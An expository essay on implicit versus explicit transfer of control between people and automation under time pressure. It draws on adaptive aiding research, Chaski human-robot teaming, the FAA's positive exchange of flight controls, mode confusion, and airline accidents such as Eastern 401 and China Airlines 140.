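# Implicit and explicit transfer of control between humans and automation under time pressure

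## What it means for control to pass between a person and a machine

A transfer of control is a change in whether a person or a machine decides and acts on a task. Such transfers are common in airline flying. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff, may hand vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Inagaki (2003) uses this example in *Adaptive Automation* to show that a fixed division of labour is impractical, because either the pilots or the automation would have to do each job for the whole flight.

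A transfer of control is explicit when it happens through an overt command, request or acknowledgement, as when a pilot presses a button to engage the autopilot. It is implicit when control moves without such an exchange, because one party infers from a model, behaviour or workload that it should. Interest in letting the division of labour shift during the work goes back to the 1970s, when a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois was trying to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit. Its investigators found that the pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action, and they came to think that many tasks need not be permanently assigned to either one. It is harder to decide whether the machine may reassign a task without asking, especially when there is little time to ask.

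### Trading and sharing

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) distinguished between trading and sharing control, and later work builds on this distinction. A person and a machine trade control when they do the same task at different times, and share control when they do it at the same time. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, hands control of speed to the car. If the steering wheel pushes back gently as the car drifts out of its lane, the driver and the car share control of the steering.

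The definitions leave open what counts as the same task. Inagaki counts control as shared when a driver steers while a computer manages the speed. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, split driving into steering, speed control and monitoring. Under that division, the same driver and computer share neither steering nor speed control, because the driver does all of the first and the computer all of the second. The finer division suits the study of transfers better because it specifies which task is transferred.

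Lu and colleagues draw each control task as a pair of switches and a pair of weights. In simplified form, the steering command that reaches the car is

command = (S₁ × K₁ × driver's input) + (S₂ × K₂ × machine's input)

where each S is a switch, 0 or 1, and each K is a weight. Under trading, exactly one switch is on, its weight is 1, and a transfer flips the pair. Under sharing, both switches are on and the weights settle who has how much influence. Both switches can also be off, in which case nobody is steering. A transfer in which one party lets go before the other has taken hold would produce exactly that.

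Monitoring can change without a transfer of control. Lu and colleagues give the driver an attention level from 0 (asleep at the wheel) to 1 (fully aware of the road). A driver who looks down at a phone while the automation drives lowers that level but moves no switch, so the automation keeps control. The lapse matters later, when control returns to a driver who has not been watching the road.

### Who starts the transfer and who ends up with control

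Most transfers can be classified by which party started them and which has control afterwards. Lu and colleagues base their classification on these two distinctions, and driving has a familiar example of each combination.

| | Person in control afterwards | Machine in control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Person starts it** | Override by the person: a driver on a quiet motorway switches cruise control off | Handover: the driver switches cruise control on |
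| **Machine starts it** | Takeover: the automation detects a crash ahead that it cannot handle and warns the driver to take the wheel | Override by the machine: the car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to the vehicle in front |

In both kinds of override, the party that starts the transfer also receives control and is usually ready for it. Takeovers and handovers carry a different risk because one party starts the transfer and the other has to cope with it. Lu and colleagues therefore make whoever has control beforehand responsible for making sure the other party is able to drive and for preparing it to receive control.

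If a car displays a message that automated driving is available and the driver accepts, the driver started the transfer, because the car only suggested it. A person may also have to take over when the automation could have kept driving. Some traffic-jam assistants, for example, have a software rule that returns control to the driver once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for a set period, between about 10 and 30 seconds depending on the manufacturer.

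Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found inconsistencies in 73 of them. Some authors used "takeover" for any transfer, some only for a driver regaining control, and some as a synonym for "handover". Maggi and colleagues propose using the two words for parallel processes in every transfer, with one party taking control while the other gives it. This is tidy, but neither word then indicates who initiated the transfer. In the table's narrower usage, each word specifies both the initiator and the direction.

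### Four meanings of "implicit"

Knowing who started a transfer and who received control is not enough to tell whether the transfer was implicit. Authors use "implicit" for at least four different properties, and a transfer can have any one of them without the others.

Some use "implicit" to mean that the machine decides the allocation. Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation between Humans and Machines*, call an allocation explicit when the operator controls it through an interface and implicit when the computer manages it. Automation is adaptive if it changes its own share of the work in this way, and adaptable if only the operator changes that share. A machine that decides the allocation needs a criterion, such as a critical event, a measurement of the operator's workload or a model of the operator. In one method that Lemoine and colleagues describe, the computer tries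 successive divisions of the work to find the best performance while keeping the human's workload between a minimum and a maximum.

Others mean that the machine infers what the person intends instead of being told. In the 1980s Joel Greenstein and Mark Revesman proposed a model that would predict which tasks an operator was going to do, so that the computer could do the rest. Lemoine and colleagues found the proposal enticing but hardly feasible, given how badly earlier attempts to model human decisions had gone. In a more elaborate procedure described by Inagaki, the program compares the operator's actions with stored scripts. If no script fits, it looks for a plan that would explain the actions given the operator's known goals, and it sends any actions it still can't explain to an error monitor. Inferred transfer is meant to follow the person's wishes and fails when the machine guesses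 them wrong, whereas a machine that allocates tasks by workload can go against those wishes.

Whether an action counts as a command or as mere behaviour is partly a design choice. Under the international standard that Maggi and colleagues discuss, steering or braking above a threshold counts as a clear request to switch the automation off, as does pressing a button, but resting the hands on the wheel does not. A driver who accidentally jerks the wheel past the threshold has therefore issued a command.

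A transfer may also be implicit in that nobody announces it. Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At levels 7 to 9 the computer always acts without approval, and the levels differ only in whether it informs the person afterwards every time, on request, or only when it decides to. The scale therefore combines who decides and who is told in a single ranking, although they are separate matters. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, report a related objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control and puts the two on separate axes.

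Transferring control without a signal makes mode confusion likely. Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is doing or who is in control, and it can occur even when a person starts the transfer. As Lu and colleagues point out, a driver can switch the automation on by accident. If no signal follows, the driver may not know that control has passed to the machine.

Finally, control can shift gradually. In the steering formula, both switches stay on while the weights change, so the machine contributes a little more force and the driver a little less. Some researchers describe this as a valve between the two rather than a switch. There is no moment at which control passes, and any weight chosen to mark the machine's takeover, such as 0.5 or 0.9, would be arbitrary. This is sharing, and it is implicit only in the weak sense that there is no event to make explicit.

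### One transfer, two labels

Air traffic control shows how the meanings differ. Lemoine and colleagues built a simulator in which a radar controller worked alongside SAINTEX, an expert system that could resolve simple conflicts between aircraft. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come too close unless one changes course. SAINTEX could handle two aircraft at steady altitudes by turning one aside and later returning it to its original bearing. The controller handled anything harder.

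In the explicit mode, the controller started with control of every aircraft. The screen used a special colour to mark the conflicts that SAINTEX could solve, and the flight strip (the record of one aircraft's flight plan) showed the proposed turn and the deadline for ordering it. A controller who felt overloaded selected a conflict and handed it to SAINTEX.

In the implicit mode, the simulator estimated the demands of the current traffic. When they exceeded a maximum, it gave SAINTEX the solvable conflict with the nearest deadline, without the controller choosing to hand it over. SAINTEX then displayed its solution on the flight strips.

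The transfer was implicit because the machine decided on it, but the machine also announced it, which made it as open as any explicit transfer, although nobody had to acknowledge it. The decision was based on traffic demand, not on a guess about the controller's intentions. Control of a whole conflict passed at once rather than gradually.

The two modes differed both in who decided the allocation and in whether the controller could change it. In the explicit mode, a controller could change the allocation of a solvable conflict until SAINTEX's deadline passed, whereas in the implicit mode the controller could not change it. Nine qualified controllers tried both modes, and their results may reflect either difference or both.

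### What makes time short

Ten seconds is plenty for some transfers and hopeless for others. The time budget is the time between the start of a transfer and the moment by which the new controller must have acted. Two things have to fit inside it. One is the exchange: noticing that control should pass, issuing the request or command, and waiting for a reply if the design calls for one. The other is recovery, the time that the new controller needs to grasp the situation and act on it competently. What remains is

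slack = time budget − (exchange time + recovery time)

Time pressure rises as the slack shrinks. Once it falls below zero, the transfer comes too late.

According to Maggi and colleagues, the international standard for automated driving makes the same subtraction for takeovers. Timing starts when the car issues its request. Take-over time runs until the driver first intervenes, and intervention time covers the manoeuvre the situation requires. The standard subtracts both from the total time budget to get the remaining action time. Measuring only the first intervention can miss part of the transfer. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, a simulator study with 20 drivers, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues issued requests 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event. Driving took 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover to return to normal, so a ten-second budget can be long enough for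 the driver to take the wheel but too short to restore normal driving.

Where the time in a transfer goes depends on whether the person or the machine receives control. Lu and colleagues assume that the automation always watches the road, whoever is driving. If so, a machine that receives control has little to recover, and the exchange takes most of the transfer time. A person who receives control may have been reading, in which case recovery takes most of the time and skipping the exchange saves little. If the machine also skips the announcement, the person cannot begin to recover until they happen to notice the transfer.

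### The claim that implicit transfer works better when time is short

The argument for the claim comes from the engineer William Rouse, who wrote in 1988, in a passage Inagaki quotes, that when an aid is most needed, "humans will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". A person with enough spare capacity to instruct the machine could probably have done the task without it. On this view, people become less able to ask for help as they need it more, so a design that requires a command will have the longest delay when the command is most urgent.

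Rouse's point applies directly to transfers that the machine decides. These relieve the person of both the judgement and the command, and the gain should be largest when control passes to the machine. The point also applies to inferred transfers, provided the inferences are accurate enough. A wrong guess takes time to notice and reverse, and under time pressure this may take longer than giving the command would have.

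Time pressure is a much weaker reason for omitting the announcement of a transfer than for not waiting for an acknowledgement. At level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, so the announcement doesn't delay the action. Waiting for an acknowledgement can use up time. Omitting the announcement as well at most spares an overloaded person one more message. A result in favour of an "implicit" mode supports omitting the announcement only if the machine also gave none in that mode, which was not the case in the air traffic simulator.

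The claim does not apply to gradual shifts of control, because they have no moment of transfer, and so no exchange to skip and no point from which to measure time. Sharing control may still work better than trading it under time pressure, but testing this requires comparing sharing with trading, whether explicit or implicit.

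## The case for transfer without a command

William Rouse's argument about the overloaded operator grew out of cockpit research he led at the University of Illinois in the 1970s. In *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer*, Rouse (1976) proposed an early version of what became known as adaptive aiding, in which a computer, without being asked, takes on more of the work when the person has too much to do and gives it back afterwards.

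### Adaptive aiding

*Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), which reports research for NASA, treats the pilot and the computer as two servers sharing one queue. Faults in the fuel, electrical or hydraulic systems join the queue at random, and either server can deal with them. Both servers make mistakes, and each has imperfect information about what the other is doing. The designer must decide when the second server, the computer, should start work.

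Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, gave two reasons for not having the computer help all the time: the pilot is probably better at the tasks and only lacks time, and people with too little to do become less vigilant. In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations* (1979), they therefore made the computer a backup that accepts responsibility when the person's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload is acceptable again.

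The trigger is the size of the backlog:

N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + c_K n_K

Here n₁ is the number of events waiting in the first subsystem, c₁ is a weight for how much a delay there matters, and so on for all K subsystems. The computer switches on when N exceeds an upper threshold M and off when N falls to a lower threshold m. The right value of M depends on what else the pilot is doing. Chu and Rouse simulated 10,000 events to find thresholds that would keep the pilot busy about 70 percent of the time. With an autopilot flying and few events arriving, M was 7. It dropped to 3 if events arrived twice as often or if the pilot had to fly by hand, and to 1 if both were true, which means the computer should then help almost as soon as events start to wait.

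Chu and Rouse then tried the policy on eight engineering students, who each completed 16 runs in a simulated cockpit. The screen showed a flight map and six dials. When a dial's pointer swung downwards, the student had to select that subsystem on a keypad and work through a checklist. The autopilot flew the aircraft in some runs, the student flew it in others, and in some the autopilot could fail. The average time from the start of an event to the end of its checklist was as follows:

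| | No aid | Computer aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot flying, few events | 9.7 s | 9.8 s | +1% |
| Autopilot flying, many events | 15.8 s | 13.2 s | −17% |
| Student flying, few events | 23.6 s | 17.2 s | −27% |
| Student flying, many events | 27.8 s | 19.2 s | −31% |

The aid made no difference when the students had little to do and the most difference when they were flying by hand with events arriving quickly, as we would expect from Rouse's argument. The students also rated the work as less effortful with the aid, although it did not make their flying more accurate.

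In the runs where the autopilot could fail, Chu and Rouse compared a fixed threshold of 3 with an adaptive one that dropped to 1 whenever the student had to take over the flying. With many events, the average wait was 19.0 seconds without aid, 15.5 with the fixed threshold and 13.3 with the adaptive one. The adaptive threshold did not reduce the students' effort ratings any further than the fixed one did. Chu and Rouse thought this was probably because it operated so rarely and the students were too busy restoring the autopilot to notice the computer's extra help.

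Chu and Rouse's experiment is good evidence that help from a machine that decides when to step in can be better than no help. It does not establish that such help is better than help on request, because no student could summon the computer with a command. The computer also made no errors, which favors any policy that uses it more. It still announced each transfer. Before it dealt with an event, a symbol flashed on the screen for up to four seconds, which delayed its response but let the student take the job instead. The student could also override any of the computer's decisions.

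### Predicting what the operator will do next

A threshold determines when the computer helps but not which task it takes. If the pilot and the computer both choose the most urgent event, one of them wastes effort. In Chu and Rouse's cockpit, the flashing symbol helped prevent this duplication, and the computer also monitored the keypad and control stick to see what the student was doing. Joel Greenstein, who had worked on models of human decisions in Rouse's group, and Mark Revesman instead used their predictive model of the operator to keep the computer and the operator from taking the same task.

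*Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (1983) describes a model that makes such predictions in two stages. The first stage uses discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into groups, to estimate the probability that the operator has noticed that each task needs doing. The second stage uses those probabilities to calculate the operator's best next action through dynamic programming, a method for optimising a series of decisions. The computer treats that action as its forecast of what the operator will do, and works on something else. The first stage is needed because people cannot attend to a failure they have not noticed. The computer should handle those failures, as well as any that the operator has noticed but will not get to for a while.

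In the tests, people monitored machines for failures in a simulated sheet-metal plant. The model's first stage alone correctly predicted over 80 percent of their actions, and the full model predicted nearly 85 percent. Greenstein and Revesman (1986), in *Development and Validation of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking*, reported accuracy above 80 percent over a range of situations. When the computer then worked alongside the person, performance was significantly better when the computer used the model than when it ignored it. Revesman and Greenstein (1986), in *Application of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking for Human-Computer Communication*, found that the model improved the human's performance without worsening the computer's.

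Comparing implicit communication with explicit communication is a stronger test than comparing it with a computer that ignores the operator's plans. Greenstein and Revesman (1986) simulated both kinds of communication in *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation*. Under implicit communication, the computer predicted the human's planned actions from a model of the human's strategy, while under explicit communication the human transmitted each decision. The value of explicit communication depended on how long the human took to transmit plans. The value of implicit communication depended on how well the model predicted the human's actions and how the computer used those predictions to allocate tasks. Greenstein and Revesman thought perhaps their most interesting finding was that even a model with modest predictive validity could improve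 the performance of the whole system.

A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that k tasks are waiting and the computer picks one at random. It picks the task that the operator is about to do with probability 1/k. Now give the computer a model that correctly names the operator's next task with probability p, and let it choose at random among the other tasks. The two can only collide if the model is wrong, so

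chance of collision = (1 − p) / (k − 1)

With four tasks waiting, a computer that has no model of the operator collides with the operator by choosing the same task 25 percent of the time. A model that predicts the operator's choice correctly only 40 percent of the time reduces collisions to 20 percent, and one that is right 80 percent of the time reduces them to below 7 percent. With k tasks waiting, a model reduces collisions if its accuracy p exceeds 1/k, the accuracy of a random guess.

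The calculation leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the computer avoids a task because it predicts that the operator will do it, the operator goes elsewhere, and nobody does it. When the neglected task is the most urgent one, a single such mistake can do more harm than several collisions. This is one reason the allocation strategy matters as well as the model. A computer might, for instance, ignore weak predictions or pick up a task the operator has left alone for too long.

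The simulations weaken Lemoine and colleagues' objection that such a model was hardly feasible, since the model does not have to reproduce the operator's reasoning. But they do not refute it, because the sheet-metal plant gave people one kind of job, and a pilot or an air traffic controller has many more options to choose from. There must also be a break-even point where the harm from wrong predictions cancels out the time saved by not asking, and simulated operators can only suggest where it lies. *An Empirical Comparison of Model-Based and Explicit Communication* (Greenstein, Arnaut and Revesman, 1986) compared the two approaches using real operators.

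### What human teams do under pressure

Research on human teams has produced a similar argument. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty (1999) studied teams that had trained to adapt to stress. They argue that good teams coordinate explicitly, through orders and requests, while the workload is low. As it rises, they shift to implicit coordination, in which members anticipate what their teammates will need and supply it before anyone asks. Under heavy workload, teams that used more implicit coordination tended to make fewer errors.

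The usual explanation is that team members spend time and mental effort on exchanging information, which Jean MacMillan and colleagues (2004) called "communication overhead". Requests may create especially high overhead because they interrupt two people. The person asking has to stop and wait, and the person answering has to put down one job, deal with the question and find their place again. Shah (2011), in *Fluid Coordination of Human-Robot Teams*, a thesis on robots that work alongside people, considers the effort of switching between tasks as an explanation for the benefits of implicit communication.

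A later experiment examined more closely what the better teams told each other. Thirteen teams of four people searched nine virtual rooms for coloured blocks and carried them to a drop zone as fast as they could. Members could not see where their teammates were and could communicate only through messages chosen from menus. The easiest task called for six blue blocks, and the hardest for six blocks in a set order of colours. The researchers counted commands and requests as explicit messages and unprompted information as implicit ones. They compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest.

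On the two harder tasks, the fast teams sent implicit messages at a significantly higher rate than the slow teams. They also had a higher anticipation ratio (total messages divided by requests). On the easiest task, the rate of implicit messages did not differ significantly between fast and slow teams. The fast teams also seemed to send more messages about the blocks that the team needed next, rather than general reports of where they were. That result is less certain, because its p-value on the hardest task was .039 and the researchers had set a stricter cut-off of .017 to allow for running several tests.

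Fast teams may have anticipated well because they were good at the task, rather than performing well because they anticipated. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers sorted teams by speed afterwards and did not assign them a way of communicating. It also does not support the idea that good coordination involves few messages. Across all teams, the number of messages per block rose from 1.4 on the easiest task to 3.4 on the hardest.

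In research on human teams, "implicit" has a different meaning from those common in work on automation. A teammate who types that Room A2 contains a yellow block has sent an implicit message if nobody asked for it, even though everyone can read it. Automation researchers would call the same message an announcement. The evidence from human teams therefore supports making fewer requests and giving fewer orders, but not changing who does what without telling anyone. Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011) review the research on teams under stress in *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, and report that teams performed better the more their members updated each other on their progress.

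### From human teammates to machines

People can stop asking each other for things because they can predict each other. Members of a good team know the task and each other's abilities, and have similar expectations about what should happen next. Researchers call this a shared mental model, and teams usually acquire it by training together. Even the block-searching teams had three practice sessions first, and the researchers acknowledged that people new to the task might have behaved differently.

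A long history together may matter less than one would expect. *Team coordination dynamics* compared intact teams with mixed teams, whose members had not worked together for long, and found that the mixed teams adapted better to unexpected obstacles. If knowing the task and the roles matters more than knowing the particular people, that is encouraging for human-machine teams, because a machine can be given a description of the task but has no history with its teammates.

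Greenstein and Revesman's model lets the computer predict the operator, but the operator also has to predict the computer, or else will waste time checking on it. Human teammates can predict each other with little effort because they think in similar ways. A machine's designers have to help the operator predict it, for example with a simple rule that the operator can learn or a display like Chu and Rouse's flashing symbol.

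Chaski, the system that Shah and colleagues built, replaces the shared mental model with a written plan. The plan lists the activities, their order and deadlines, who can do each one, and how long each would take. For every activity the plan sets limits on the time between its start and its end:

a ≤ (end time − start time) ≤ b

The time limits for a task depend on who does it. Fetching a bag of building blocks from across a room had limits of 15 to 30 seconds for a person and 65 to 120 seconds for the robot. Chaski chooses each robot action just before it starts, rather than dividing up the jobs in advance. It considers only actions that still allow the team to meet its deadlines, and favors those that keep the person from having to wait.

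In some earlier planning systems, reassigning tasks required a new plan, which could take tens or even hundreds of seconds to compute. A robot that pauses for a minute to replan loses any advantage it gained by not needing a command. Chaski works out the consequences of the possible assignments beforehand and stores them in a compact form. On plans of moderate size, it responded within 250 milliseconds, roughly human reaction time, in 89 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for an older method.

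Shah and colleagues tested Chaski with 16 people, who each built three block structures with help from a mobile robot named Nexi. Only the person could build. Either partner could fetch the six bags of materials, but limits on the person's fetching meant Nexi had to bring at least three. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to order each bag from Nexi with a spoken command. For the other half, Chaski decided which bag Nexi should bring and when. In both groups, the person and the robot said aloud when they started and finished an activity.

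| | Spoken commands | Chaski |
|---|---|---|
| Person idle, first trial | 45 s | 5 s |
| Person idle, second trial | 43 s | 8 s |
| Time to finish, first trial | 15.4 min | 13.6 min |
| Time to finish, second trial | 12.1 min | 11.2 min |

The difference in idle time, the time participants spent watching the robot without handling materials, was statistically significant, but the difference in completion time was not. With eight people in each group and large variation between them, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on completion time. Even so, the reduction in idle time was only about 38 seconds of a nearly 14-minute task, or less than 5 percent. Participants who worked with Chaski agreed more strongly that the robot was trustworthy, but this was the only significant difference among 17 questionnaire statements, and with that many comparisons it could well be due to chance.

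Chaski mostly relieved people of having to think ahead for both themselves and the robot. One participant who gave spoken commands said the team's fluency had depended on their own foresight and ability to multitask, and that if they asked for materials in the wrong order, the fault was theirs. People might have avoided much of the waiting if they could have given Nexi the whole list of bags at the start, but Shah and colleagues did not test that arrangement. Time pressure was also mild, since participants tried to beat a stated best time but nothing went wrong if they were slow.

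The experiment supports the claim that a robot can take over some of the anticipating that human teammates do for each other. Chaski could do this because the designers had supplied the plan and the person kept announcing progress in set phrases. It did not try to infer the person's intentions, and software could bypass the speech recognition when it failed. It also could not replan if someone changed course halfway through an activity, so the rules required both partners to finish any activity they had announced. People working under time pressure in a cockpit or an operating theatre often have to abandon a job halfway, and a partner that relies on their last announcement would then act on a plan they had dropped.

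## The case for announced and acknowledged transfer

Supporters of announced and acknowledged transfer hold that both parties should always know who has control, because a mistake about this does far more harm than the delay of an announcement. Two pilots may each believe that the other is flying, which leaves the aircraft with no one flying it, or each believe that they have control and work against each other. An announcement takes a second or two, whereas either mistake can last until the aircraft behaves alarmingly.

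The argument still applies when time is short. If a person who receives control without a signal takes d seconds to notice, that delay replaces the exchange time in the calculation of slack:

slack = time budget − (d + recovery time)

Skipping the exchange therefore saves time only if the person notices the transfer before the exchange would have ended. People can be slow to notice. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Reluctance to take over from a captain probably explains part of that delay, but a spoken exchange takes only a few seconds.

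When control passes from the person to the machine, the person has nothing to recover. But they may carry on with the task and end up working against a machine they don't know is in control.

### The spoken exchange of flight controls

A flight instructor and a student pass control back and forth throughout a lesson, and each has a working set of controls. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a three-step spoken exchange for each transfer. The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) attributes numerous accidents to pilots who misunderstood who was flying.

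A flight instructor and student agree on the procedure before takeoff. To hand over control, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls," so the student knows to start flying, which might not be clear from a loosened grip. The student immediately answers, "I have the flight controls." Without that answer, the instructor might let go when the student had not heard. The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls," so the student knows that the instructor heard the answer and is no longer flying. The FAA also recommends looking to see that the other person has the controls, since a student can give the right answer out of habit without taking them.

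A student who is giving control back keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls." Under this rule, if one of them mishears, both hold the controls for a moment, which is usually safer than neither holding them.

No number of messages could make both pilots completely certain that they agree on who has control, because whoever speaks last cannot know that the other heard. Computer scientists call the general version the two generals problem. In practice, pilots can reasonably stop after a third message if they also glance to check and follow a rule against letting go of the controls early.

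The wording of the exchange also matters. *Assuming Control of the Aircraft*, from a US Navy flight training manual, requires pilots to use the word "controls" and forbids substitutes such as "it", which could refer to almost anything in a cockpit. Navy pilots fly with many different partners, so they all make the exchange the same way in every aircraft.

Pilots can also say the words and fail to act on them, which is why there is a visual check. In *You have the flight controls*, an article from AOPA, a US pilots' association, an examiner describes a candidate whose hands and feet crept back towards the controls until she could feel his inputs again.

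The FAA gives no accident counts in its circular and does not compare crews who use the exchange with crews who don't. The best evidence for the procedure is how widely pilots have adopted it. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* teaches it to beginners so that it becomes a habit, and Aviation Safety, a magazine for pilots, reports that airlines and corporate operators typically have similar procedures. This adoption suggests the exchange is easy enough to use in everyday flying, but we can infer little from it about how many accidents the exchange prevents.

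### Silent automation and mode confusion

Norman, a cognitive scientist, thought that accidents blamed on too much automation were really due to too little feedback from it. He imagines one captain who hands the flying to an autopilot and another who hands it to the first officer. The flying is automatic as far as either captain is concerned. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot compensates without any signal, whereas a first officer would probably mention having to correct the aircraft more and more.

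In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine, and the autopilot kept the aircraft steady until it could no longer compensate. Control then in effect passed back to the crew without warning, when they had too little time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

The information was available, because autopilots of this kind move the pilots' controls. Norman also describes a fuel leak in which the autopilot turned the control wheel to offset the growing imbalance. Neither pilot noticed the wheel until the flight engineer had reported an odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, where the flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. A cue that people see only if they happen to look is a poor substitute for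 an announcement.

Norman's comparison assumes a talkative first officer, but he also gives an example of a silent captain. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The first officer had told the captain that they were too low and got no reply. The captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack, but he had rarely answered such calls when he was well, so his silence did not alarm anyone. This is a strong argument for acknowledgement as well as announcement, because a missing reply is a warning only if people normally reply.

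According to Norman, designers leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. Operators need that feedback when the equipment reaches its limits. Norman later repeated his view that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because the people supervising it become complacent.

Mode confusion becomes more likely as automation gains more modes and ways of switching between them. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), argue that flexible automation gives its supervisors the extra job of tracking the active mode and what the automation is doing in it. Early systems changed mode only when an operator told them to. Later ones also change mode on their own, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe condition.

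A command can also change more than the pilot intends. Before a crash at Bangalore in 1990, a pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because of that timing, the selection also put the automation into open descent mode. The engines went to idle, and the automation did not apply the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

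Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness by having twenty airline pilots fly a simulated trip with events designed to reveal what they understood about the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65 percent did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of them said he had followed the standard procedure without understanding what was going on. Most of the problems arose in unusual situations with little time to act, the same situations in which supporters of implicit transfer expect it to help most.

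The experiment did not compare kinds of announcement, so it does not show how much a better one would have helped. It does suggest that text on a display is not enough. Pilots already have a lot to look at, and Sarter and Woods propose signalling some mode changes through sound or touch instead.

### What teammates owe each other

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what automation would have to do to work as a team member. It begins with the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement between people to coordinate and work towards shared goals. Teammates must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and they must maintain common ground, meaning their shared knowledge and assumptions.

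Under the Basic Compact, anyone who intends to drop out of the joint activity has to signal it. An autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit, without warning the crew, does not meet this requirement. The crew may take over too late or unprepared, which Klein and colleagues call a "bumpy transfer of control". They want the automation to signal that it is having trouble before it fails. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but they expect it to go off too early in some situations and too late in others.

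Their requirements also cover the receiver, because sending a signal does not ensure that anyone has understood it. During an army exercise that they observed, a critical event appeared on a display shared by the whole staff. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his officers had seen it, so he had to spend time calling the officer to get an acknowledgement.

Klein and colleagues also object that the more adaptive automation adjusts to its operator, the harder it is for the operator to predict, and the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust to it. This objection is weaker against a simple rule, such as Chu and Rouse's adaptive threshold, than against a system that changes its behaviour according to a model the operator cannot see.

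Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had named two basic properties: people should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they should be able to redirect it easily. Both lists are based on how people coordinate and how automation has failed, and neither includes a measurement of the benefit. In 2004, Klein and colleagues did not think any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact people have with each other.

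### Three accidents

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 broke off their landing at Miami because the light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down did not come on. They set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and began to investigate the light. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board believed that the captain had leaned against the control column when he turned to speak to the flight engineer. A push of about 15 pounds was enough to release the part of the autopilot that held the altitude. The rest of the autopilot stayed on and maintained the slight descent that the push had started. Neither the crew nor the autopilot was controlling the altitude. The aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 people died.

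A chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, but it came from the station of the flight engineer, who had gone below the cockpit to look at the nose wheel. The captain and first officer were busy with the light and did not react. The first officer's panel may still have shown that altitude hold was on, because his side of the system needed a harder push to release it.

On 23 March 1994, a captain on Aeroflot Flight 593, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong, let his two children take turns in his seat while the autopilot was flying. His teenage son held the wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot then disconnected from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that bank the aircraft, but kept its other functions. The boy now controlled the bank without knowing it. The official Russian investigation found that the A310 had no warning for this partial disconnection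 and that the pilots may not have known it could happen. The aircraft banked more and more steeply while the pilots tried to work out why it was turning. It then stalled and crashed, killing all 75 people on board.

In both accidents, a person's behaviour transferred control without a deliberate command, and the pilots did not find out in time. An announcement they could not miss might have saved both aircraft, because each was still easy to fly when the transfer happened. There were other causes, including a crew all absorbed in one faulty light and a child in a pilot's seat. Each autopilot released a function because the force on the controls was high enough, not because it had judged that a person should have control. The accidents are therefore evidence against unannounced transfers, whatever triggers them, but not against letting a machine decide when to transfer control.

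On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards a landing at Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The captain realised what had happened and told him to cancel the mode. The crew then engaged the autopilot with the go-around mode still active. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to keep descending, but the autopilot adjusted the tailplane to raise the nose.

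In that mode, pushing on the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot. The crew had to press a disconnect button or correctly select another mode. By the time they disconnected the autopilot, the tailplane was close to its nose-up limit. When the engines went to high power, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The first officer's push on the wheel showed intent about as clearly as a pilot can without words, but the autopilot was designed to give up control only on a formal command. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have made the transfer more implicit by disconnecting the autopilot in this mode when a pilot pushed firmly on the wheel. China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

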